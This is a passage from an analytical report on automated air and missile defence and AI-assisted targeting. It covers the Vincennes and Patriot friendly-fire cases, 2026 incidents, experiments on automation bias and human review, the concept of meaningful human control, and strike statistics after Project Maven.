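Better limits won't settle the whole dispute. Even in an empty desert, a launcher's crew could climb out with their hands up. A person who saw them could call off the strike, but software that detects only launchers would continue it. Supporters of preset limits can reply that such surrenders will be rare, and that a shell already in the air wouldn't stop either. Opponents think somebody should have the chance to notice a surrender, however rare it is.

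## Air and missile defence under time pressure

Armed forces automated defence first, mainly because the attacker decides when an engagement starts and how long it lasts. A ship's crew who are unsure about an incoming object have only until it arrives to decide what to do, while an officer who is unsure about a truck can often ask for another look.

### The time budget

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, and the crew must destroy it before it comes within 5 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers those 25 kilometres in 83 seconds. At 850 metres a second it takes 29 seconds. If ten of the faster missiles arrive together, one operator has under three seconds for each.

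Much of this time is unavailable for decisions. The table assumes that the radar takes eight seconds to establish what the object is doing and that an interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second. The last row also includes three seconds for the crew to see whether the first interceptor missed, and time to fire another.

| Time left for decisions | One missile at 300 m/s | One missile at 850 m/s | Ten missiles at 850 m/s, for each |
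|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period from 30 km to 5 km | 83 s | 29 s | 2.9 s |
| After tracking and the interceptor's flight | 70 s | 16 s | 1.6 s |
| With time for a second shot | 60 s | 1.6 s | 0.2 s |

The curve of the earth hides a sea-skimming missile flying at 5 metres from a radar 20 metres above the water until the two are about 28 kilometres apart, so a more powerful radar would not help much. An aircraft with its own radar can detect the missile from further away, if one is nearby and can pass on its data.

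### From radar track to launch

Defensive software starts by joining successive radar detections into a *track*, which gives an object's position, height, speed and direction. It then *classifies* the object using its speed, its flight path and identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is little evidence that it is hostile, because it may be an airliner without the military code or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

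Next, the software *ranks* the threats, usually by how soon they will arrive. A missile 20 kilometres away flying at 850 metres a second will arrive in 24 seconds, sooner than one 8 kilometres away flying at 250 metres a second. For rockets that follow a ballistic arc, the software can also predict where they will land. Israel's Iron Dome uses this prediction to ignore rockets heading for open ground, which saves interceptors.

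The software then *assigns* interceptors, a weapon-target assignment problem it has only seconds to solve, and a person or the system *fires*. Ranking and assignment both depend on the classification. If the software labels an airliner as a missile, the later steps may work perfectly and still send an interceptor at the airliner.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes

In manual mode, a person chooses the target and orders the launch. In semi-automatic mode, the software prepares the engagement and a person approves it. In automatic mode, the software fires at anything that meets criteria set beforehand, unless someone stops it. Armed forces keep many exact settings secret, so the table shows only how four systems broadly work.

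| System | With a person approving | In automatic mode | What the operator can still do in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, on warships | Sailors order a launch or approve one that the software has prepared | Fires at tracks that fit preset rules, such as a speed, height and direction | Change the rules beforehand; block launches with a master switch |
| Patriot, on land | The crew decides whether to engage a target that the system has selected | Engages the target independently | Change the mode or halt an engagement before launch |
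| Close-in guns such as Phalanx | The gun finds and follows a target, and a sailor permits it to fire | Searches, follows, fires and checks the result | Order it to hold fire; keep it on standby when friendly aircraft are near |
| Iron Dome, on land | The software predicts the landing point and proposes an interceptor, and a soldier approves | Public accounts differ on whether crews ever let it fire without approval | Set the defended area; withhold fire, if the crew has time |

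With 16 seconds left for decisions about the same ten fast missiles, an operator who needs ten seconds to handle each one by hand can engage only one. If approving a prepared launch takes three seconds, the operator can engage five, and the other five get through. In automatic mode, the system can engage all ten if it has enough interceptors and can guide them at the same time, but the operator has only 1.6 seconds per missile to notice a mistake and stop it.

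The veto is therefore of little use in the kind of attack that automatic mode is designed for. The more important human decision is when to switch that mode on. A captain has good reason to switch it on when on the open sea after learning of a missile launch, but to leave it off beside a busy airport.

### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order himself. His ship had the Aegis combat system, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the data from its sensors were accurate. The data showed an aircraft climbing slowly through a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards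 them.

The crew probably first took the airliner for a fighter because of an IFF reading. Soon after the aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, which both airliners and Iranian fighters used, a crew member detected a military code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The airliner was not sending that code. The crew member had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a reply from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's control room challenged the F-14 label.

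A separate mistake concerned the aircraft's height. Rogers received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. An officer then began reporting that it was descending, and Rogers ordered the launch about 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The airliner was in fact above 13,000 feet and still climbing.

The investigators could not explain this error, but *H-020-1*, a later account by the Naval History and Heritage Command, suggests how part of it happened. Aegis gave each track a number. Rogers asked about track 4474, the number he knew for the approaching aircraft, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had changed the airliner's number to 4131, which another ship had given it, and reassigned 4474 to an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf, so the answer described the jet. This may not explain every report that the airliner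 was descending, since the officer said he made several and three colleagues supported him.

The other ship was the frigate USS Sides, whose captain had worked out that the contact was an airliner. He saw it climbing and detected none of an F-14's radio emissions. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed its crew had a better picture from Aegis than he did.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the inquiry and concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, the aircraft was heading straight for it and ignored repeated radio warnings, and Rogers had less than five minutes. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired even without the F-14 label or the wrong height. As head of the armed forces, Crowe had an interest in that conclusion. But if he was right, knowing the correct height would not have saved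 the airliner, because the crew treated every unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile until something proved otherwise.

Crowe still proposed that the large shared screen show whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending" and separate vital information from the rest. The inquiry also recommended a stronger role for the officer who coordinates air defence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the defence secretary announced modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and the Navy disciplined nobody.

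### The Patriot losses of 2003

Unlike in the Vincennes case, where people misread correct data, the system itself misidentified the aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down during the invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had fired on two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three aircrew. The system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal, and the other as a ballistic missile.

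A Patriot crew sees such conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado "fired in perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, and that the Tornado's IFF transponder was faulty, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

A broken transponder on one aircraft was only part of the cause. The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF system had performed "very poorly" in general, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so crews often had nobody to ask. Training was another cause, according to an Army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003). For 12 years, officers had practised mainly against ballistic missiles, and some had lost skills they needed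 to keep track of aircraft.

The Patriot batteries operated largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. The Patriots engaged nine, apparently all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. They also wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft. That is about one for every 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of the 11 targets the board counts. The share was this high because almost everything in view was harmless, as with the rare launchers among 10,000 vehicles.

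The board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changing the software, displays and training to give operators more control. By December 2004 the U.S. Army said it had improved Patriot through changes to hardware, software and tactics. But giving operators more control can also slow their response. The board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time, and a crew that pauses to check whether a target is a friendly jet may lose the seconds it needs to stop a missile.

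Crews have continued to make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 Gulf war

The clearest friendly-fire case in the war that the US and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 may not have involved an automated defence. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on 2 March, and all six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) relayed a report that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot them down. According to AVweb,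 the pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, though Central Command had not confirmed this.

Central Command opened an investigation, but no official findings seem to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026, updated in October) lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. If a pilot did shoot them down, the case is poor evidence about automatic fire, but it shows how easily people misidentify aircraft when enemy drones are also in the sky.

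The evidence is better for a Patriot explosion over Bahrain on 9 March, which injured 32 people and wrecked homes in the Mahazza neighbourhood. Central Command said an Iranian drone had hit the area. Landay, Pell and Hartman (2026) report in *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* that Bahrain later acknowledged a Patriot was involved and said the missile had intercepted a drone in mid-air. Three researchers, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, traced the missile's path from a video and satellite images, and judged with moderate-to-high confidence that it came from an American battery. Their *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (2026) attributes most of the damage to the interceptor's explosion.

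Neither government has published evidence of a drone there, and the researchers had no missile or drone fragments to examine. They could not tell whether the Patriot malfunctioned or someone deliberately aimed it low. Either way, people on the ground were at risk, even if the defenders identified their target correctly. Software that classifies only the object in the air does not account for the houses below it.

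The Army did investigate a failure of the opposite kind, in which an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March, about 20 minutes after loudspeakers had announced an "all clear". The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes a heavily redacted Army report of nearly 400 pages, which found that radar never detected the drone. Automatic fire would not have helped, because it needs a track to act on.

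### Defending against drones

By early November, the Pentagon had sent more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to Central Command in 2026, MeriTalk reports. Those systems, together with about 1,300 attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed vessels, drew on about $782 million. If that sum covers everything, the counter-drone systems cost less than $33,000 each on average, so most are probably fairly simple devices, not missile batteries. The announcement does not break the systems down by type or name the command software that connects them.

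Counter-drone command software, such as Anduril's Lattice, has to combine data from several sensors because each has gaps. Radar can detect a small drone but may confuse it with a bird. A radio detector can recognise a drone's control signal but misses drones that fly without a control link. A camera can confirm an object's shape once another sensor has located it. The software then has to suggest a response. A jammer is cheap, but it is useless against a drone that needs no link and may bring down friendly drones. A gun or an interceptor works against drones with or without a link, but scatters debris.

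Small drones are slow, so the time pressure comes from their number. A drone detected 3 kilometres away and flying at 40 metres a second takes about a minute to come within 500 metres. If 20 arrive together, one operator has about three seconds for each. That is about as long as for each of the ten supersonic missiles, but the drones are harder to identify. Both sides may fly the same commercial model, and in that case the software can tell them apart only if it has a current position for every friendly drone. A position that is 30 seconds old could be wrong by 1.2 kilometres.

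Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wants officials to approve counter-drone systems faster. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use these systems as a "risk of inaction". A Pentagon release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer says legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days. The armed services are not to repeat a weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

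That is sensible for a jammer that has already passed the same tests elsewhere. It is harder to apply to software, because an update to the detection model may change which objects the system labels as hostile even if the hardware stays the same. Someone has to recognise that update as a material change. The policy also gives officials a reason to say yes, because they must explain any refusal in writing. The release adds that the policy does not permit anyone to compromise safety.

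### The software for Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, is meant to connect sensors and interceptors on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The head of US Northern Command says its software must bring together "probably a dozen or more" separate command systems on one screen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, calls this software the "glue layer".

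Nine companies are building it. Six formed a consortium, and the Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. GovConWire (2026) names Anduril and Palantir among the members. Each company has its own contract, and together they decide who builds which part. They can vote to remove a member that falls behind, though Guetlein's chief engineer has the final say. The government acts as lead integrator and owns the technical baseline, which is the agreed description of the system that all nine build to.

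Guetlein said in March 2026 that a live demonstration showed the software was "comparable" to what the Army and the Missile Defense Agency already had. Two larger tests followed, at least one of them at White Sands Missile Range in June. AFCEA (2026), a military communications association, describes both as live-fire exercises. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that they were meant to test the software and new links between sensors and weapons over greater distances than before.

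Officials called the results promising but published no figures for targets hit, tracks confused or time taken. It is also unclear whether the tests included friendly or civilian aircraft, a case worth testing given the Patriot losses. The Pentagon plans to start adding interceptors to the network by summer 2027 and to have an initial capability in 2028. Larger tests depend on funding that Congress had not yet approved when Gibson spoke.

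Golden Dome would also leave very little time for decisions. A long-range missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and a space-based interceptor meant to hit the missile during that time needs some of those minutes to reach it. A commander may therefore have only a minute or two to decide whether the rocket is an attack or a satellite launch, and would have to settle much of that question beforehand.

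### Is defensive automation easier to accept?

Many people who object to autonomous attack accept a gun that shoots down missiles by itself. The defender guards a known area, such as a ship and the water around it. The target is usually a machine with nobody inside, and few harmless objects move the way it does. If each shot required approval, the defender could be killed before the approval came.

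How confident a crew should be that an unidentified object is hostile before firing depends on what else it might be. Suppose a hostile object would kill 37 sailors if the crew held fire, the number who died when Iraqi missiles hit USS Stark in 1987. If the object might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, firing saves lives on average only when the chance that it is hostile exceeds 290 ÷ (290 + 37), or about 89 per cent. If it could only be a missile or a false radar echo, a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor and may endanger people below, but firing makes sense at a far lower probability. This rough calculation leaves out commanders' duties to their crews, but it explains why the same automatic rule can be reasonable in some places but reckless in others.

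Speed helps to separate these cases. No airliner now flies at 850 metres a second, so a ship could let its software fire automatically at objects that fast and require approval for slower ones. A missile at 300 metres a second leaves about 70 seconds for a decision if it comes alone. Such a rule would not have saved Flight 655, because Rogers ordered that launch himself. The rule also depends on the software identifying fast objects correctly, and in 2003 Patriot software misclassified an ordinary jet as a ballistic missile.

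The argument for automation is weakest for drones. They can arrive in numbers no operator could handle, but they are slow, look like friendly drones, and often fly over places where people live. At a desert outpost with none of its own aircraft in the air, automatic fire at every small drone might endanger almost nobody. But Mahazza is on the same island as an oil refinery that Iran attacked that night, so defenders there had to fire over houses or risk letting drones through.

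## What a human reviewer can catch

An approval step protects people only if the reviewer would refuse a wrong target. In the launcher example, the detector flagged 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Suppose one officer checks each flag against evidence the detector never used, such as video from another drone, and accepts 90 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the false flags. Suppose a second officer sees only the detector's picture, label and score, and accepts nearly every flag.

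| Reviewer | Launchers accepted | False flags accepted | Share of accepted flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| Has independent evidence (accepts 90% of launchers, 10% of false flags) | about 40 | about 10 | 80% |
| Sees only the detector's evidence (accepts 98% and 95%) | about 44 | about 95 | 32% |
| Rejects half of all flags at random | about 22 | about 50 | 31% |

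With any of these three reviewers, a unit could truthfully report that a person had approved every target. The reviewers differ in the ratio of their acceptance rate for launchers to their acceptance rate for false flags. The officer with independent evidence accepts launchers nine times as readily as false flags, so the odds that a flag is right rise ninefold, from 45:100 before review to 405:100 after acceptance. For the officer who nearly always agrees, the ratio is about 1.03. The reviewer who rejects flags at random looks strict but has a ratio of 1, and loses half the launchers without improving the odds. None of the three can recover the five launchers that the detector missed.

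A stricter detector can make the reviewer's job harder. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports a test of how well untrained people spot the errors of face-recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining ones were harder to spot. At the strictest setting people still caught about 80 per cent of them, but they were only moderately good at telling true matches from false ones, and by the standard formula they would also have rejected about four in ten correct matches. At those rates, a reviewer in the launcher example would raise the share of correct flags from 31 to about 56 per cent, but would also reject about 20 real launchers.

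### Conditions for a useful review

A reviewer needs useful evidence beyond the detector's label, and enough time to examine it. Ideally, this evidence comes from a source that doesn't share the detector's weaknesses. Reviewers also need to know how the detector fails. An officer who has heard that it confuses irrigation pipes with launch tubes will check whether a reported launch tube is actually a pipe.

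Finding the pipes makes no difference unless the officer has the authority to refuse the strike and won't be punished for refusing. If a commander asks about every refusal but never about an approval, officers will learn to approve when in doubt.

One condition can't make up for another. Ten more minutes with the same clip may reveal nothing new, and a reviewer with only four seconds can't use a second video feed. Experiments can vary time and information fairly easily, but the pressure not to refuse a strike is harder to test because volunteers have no commander to answer to. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes a similar gap in research on overseeing AI in general, where most experiments use artificial checking tasks.

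### When people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

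They changed it 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that complete beginners distrust AI, while people who know a little overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds with two possible answers, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The fall at the end of the curve is also based on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 and the highest score was near 0.9.

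In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model gives rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

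This result is encouraging for the military, and it held after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. It doesn't show that training made the difference, because the cadets were volunteers who took the survey three years after the public did. They were also at college rather than working late into a long shift.

Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when told in the instructions that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training". The adviser with this description was no more reliable, because Kahn and colleagues had assigned right and wrong advice at random. The researchers still see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust.

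People did far worse in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each with a symbol marking the place as enemy or civilian. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

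In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy across all such cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. In an online experiment with 423 people, they reversed it in 67 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

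Much of the gap between these results and the cadets' probably comes from what people could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the wings and tail with a guide. In the robot task, the symbol was gone and participants had only a memory they didn't trust. They also rated the robot as more capable than themselves, which gave them a reason to defer to it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with military personnel. Still, an officer who has seen one short clip and can't replay it may be in a similar position.

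Expertise helps, though perhaps not by much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors who saw a wrong AI label answered wrongly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people recruited online. Participants did better on those questions when they saw no AI suggestion.

### When people reject good advice

The experiment closest to real targeting found the opposite bias. Researchers tested a detailed replica of a military targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, quoted in *AI for Military Support* (2026) on the security blog Schneier on Security, they found strong evidence that participants distrusted the software's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the advice reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

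Some of this distrust may be justified, and reducing it helps only when the software's advice is right. A strike that endangers a full apartment building should need better evidence than one in an empty field, so a person who accepts the software's recommendation in the field but questions it beside the building could be behaving sensibly.

Too much distrust still does harm, through missed launchers rather than wrong strikes. Suppose an officer accepts only half the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones. About 82 per cent of the accepted flags are right, slightly more than for the officer with independent evidence, but this officer leaves about 22 launchers in place instead of four or five.

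Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1 per cent. This seems to overstate their distrust. The paper describes the comparison as limited to trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice. It also counts people as following advice only if they switch to it, so a cadet whose first answer already matched the correct advice apparently counts as having rejected it.

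The paper also treats the Vincennes incident as a case of distrust, in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. The official inquiry, however, credited Aegis only with accurate sensor data.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied what shapes American officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. The findings could help predict whether officers would use such a system, but not whether they would notice its mistakes.

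### What to put on the reviewer's screen

In MSS, a user reviews a box and a label drawn on the imagery. Research on civilian tasks suggests that this kind of display can lead people to agree too easily. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked whether sentences written by AI were true. People did not over-rely on the AI when they saw only search results and extracts from sources, but they did when the display also included the AI's verdict and a confidence score.

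*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate where it was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. Having people answer parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers did not produce this pattern. An officer could likewise answer "Is there a tube?" and "Has this truck been at a farm?" before seeing the word "launcher".

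An AI's explanations help people more in some tasks than in others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that in visual puzzles, the AI's prediction improved people's accuracy, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. On law-school entrance test questions, explanations worked best both for accepting right answers and for recovering from wrong ones, possibly because a reader can check the logic of a verbal argument line by line. A description such as "elongated cylindrical object on flatbed" gives an officer less to check, because it fits a launch tube and a bundle of pipes equally well.

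In a study of about 200 people in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants felt more confident in their decisions when the AI advising them expressed high certainty. Their confidence was a poor warning of error, averaging between 5.8 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale when the advice was correct and between 5.6 and 5.8 when it was wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 36 people who supervised an AI programmer. They were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

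AI can still make a review faster and better if it directs people to evidence they can judge for themselves. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of debt cases used software that cited the relevant passages in court files. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement. A targeting system could similarly show the truck's earlier movements along with the original footage. However, the drone may never have filmed the side of the truck that shows the pipes, whereas a court file usually contains the document needed to settle the question.

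### Minutes per target

Twenty reviewers working without a pause for 24 hours would have 480 hours between them, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The numbers of reviewers and targets come from different events. The 1,000 targets are the reported count for the first day of the American campaign against Iran, while 20 is the size of the Scarlet Dragon targeting cell. Staff may also have prepared many of the Iranian targets long before the war. The calculation therefore doesn't show how long anyone spent on a real target.

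If each reviewer works one eight-hour shift, the average time per target falls to 9.6 minutes. If two people must check each target, each has 4.8 minutes. In that time they may also have to choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians.

Reviewers must also spend time on flags they reject. In the launcher example, the officer with independent evidence accepts about 50 of 145 flags. At that rate, the staff would have to check almost 2,900 flags to approve 1,000 targets. With eight-hour shifts, they would have just over three minutes per flag, and about 200 of the approved targets would still be wrong.

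A unit can check easy cases quickly to leave more time for hard ones. If 900 of the 1,000 targets take five minutes each, 20 people on eight-hour shifts have 51 minutes for each of the remaining 100. But if the software picks those 100 by lowest confidence score, a farm lorry that it mislabels as a launcher with high confidence will get only the five-minute check.

The right number of reviewers also depends on more than a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39 per cent of one system's work and 30 per cent of the other's to reach the same reliability.

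### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a philosophical account with two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Under this account, having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control.

*Tracking* means that the system, which includes the people as well as the software, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is counterfactual. If children were at the target, for example, would the system detect them and change the attack? Getting the right answer by luck doesn't count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures, but would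 have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The officer has half a minute to decide, with only a label and a ten-second clip to go on. If the truck carried irrigation pipes, the screen would look the same and the officer would still approve. The system therefore fails the tracking condition even when the truck really is a launcher. If the screen included the morning's footage of farm workers loading pipes, the officer could refuse, and the outcome would then depend on whether the truck was a launcher.

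The acceptance rates in the launcher example roughly measure how much an officer's decision depends on whether the vehicle is a launcher. It depends strongly on this if the officer accepts 90 per cent of launchers and 10 per cent of other vehicles, and hardly at all if the rates are 98 and 95 per cent. The rates don't measure whether the officer notices anything else, such as a minibus beside the launcher, which even an officer who is excellent at recognising launchers could miss.

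*Tracing* requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand what it does and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the developers know that the detector confuses pipes with launch tubes, but assume that officers will catch the mistake. The officers know that they will take the blame, but think the detector is more reliable than it is. Each group meets only one of the two requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe essentially this case and call it a responsibility gap. Telling the officers about the pipes might close the gap, but adding another uninformed officer would not.

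Under this account, a weapon could also be under meaningful control without anyone approving each attack, as with the munition sent into an empty desert. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this in principle, but doubt that commanders at the time understood such weapons well enough.

The account leaves difficult questions open, including whose reasons should count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on later work that separates a person's immediate intentions from their more distant aims, and points out that a system can follow the first perfectly while failing the second. For example, a commander might want a road kept open for refugees while an officer approves a series of strikes along it. The software could carry out each strike exactly as the officer intended, and together the strikes would block the road.

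Meeting both conditions doesn't make an attack right, either. A commander may have full control of an indiscriminate weapon and knowingly use it in an unlawful attack. The conditions are also hard to turn into specifications. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet described the general properties a system would need to meet them in different settings.

### Remedies for weak review

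The simplest remedy is to have the software withhold its label until the officer has studied the footage, or show it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which similar measures reduced excessive trust in AI advice about healthy meals, and suggest they might also help with life-or-death decisions.

Their own results give a reason for caution, because most participants in the robot task reversed their answer when the robot disagreed, even though they had committed to it before hearing the robot's opinion. A delay probably helps most when the officer can use it to check something. It takes fairly little staff time, since one extra minute on each of 1,000 targets adds up to less than 17 hours.

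In theory, a second reviewer can help much more. If two officers in the launcher example each accept 90 per cent of launchers and 10 per cent of false flags, and make their mistakes independently, about 36 launchers and one false flag pass both checks. The share of approved flags that are correct rises from 80 to 97 per cent, but four more launchers are missed. If the second officer sees the first one's approval and just agrees, the share stays at 80 per cent. The experiments described here tested people who reviewed alone, so this gain is only a calculation. But the jump in confidence when a robot agreed at random suggests that reviewers should give their own answers before seeing each other's.

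Perhaps the second reviewer should also be someone who hasn't spent months using the same detector. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away. Switching the software off for an afternoon may therefore not restore an officer's independent judgement.

Secretly adding false targets to the queue, such as a farm lorry, measures what reviewers catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a similar test in medicine, in which researchers planted errors in patient messages drafted by AI. The reviewing doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The study did not show that repeated tests would help reviewers catch more.

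The test needs plenty of seeds. If an officer catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 68 to 99 per cent. With 90 out of 100, the range is 82 to 95 per cent. The seeds must also resemble the mistakes the detector makes. An ordinary farm lorry is too easy to spot, and the face-recognition results suggest that the errors left by a strict detector are harder to spot. In a live operation, the unit would need a reliable way to remove every seed before an order reached a weapon, so exercises are a safer place to start.

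Refusals are easy to log, but the logs are easy to misread. In the launcher example, the officer with independent evidence refuses about 65 per cent of flags, and the one who nearly always agrees refuses about 4 per cent. A commander who knew that most flags were false would see that the low figure was a problem. But the officer who rejects flags at random refuses 50 per cent and would look diligent. To tell careful officers from those who refuse at random, the unit has to find out what the vehicles were, including those it didn't attack. It therefore has to keep a camera on some refused targets when the camera could be used elsewhere.

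A log can also discourage refusals. If officers had to log a reason only when they refused, they would face the same pressure to approve that the Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum creates. Requiring a short reason for every approval too would make the burden more even and show whether the officer had looked at anything besides the label.

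## What is known from use in war

Armed forces have used AI targeting software in combat since 2017, but they rarely disclose which strikes it contributed to. Most of the public record comes from journalists, monitoring groups and anonymous officials. Officials have described only one internal investigation that examined the software's role, into a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, and the Pentagon has not published it.

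### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's detection models arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, used those records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The counts in the table come from *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept version by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

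| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The rise in strikes accounts for most of the rise in deaths. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. That explains roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike.

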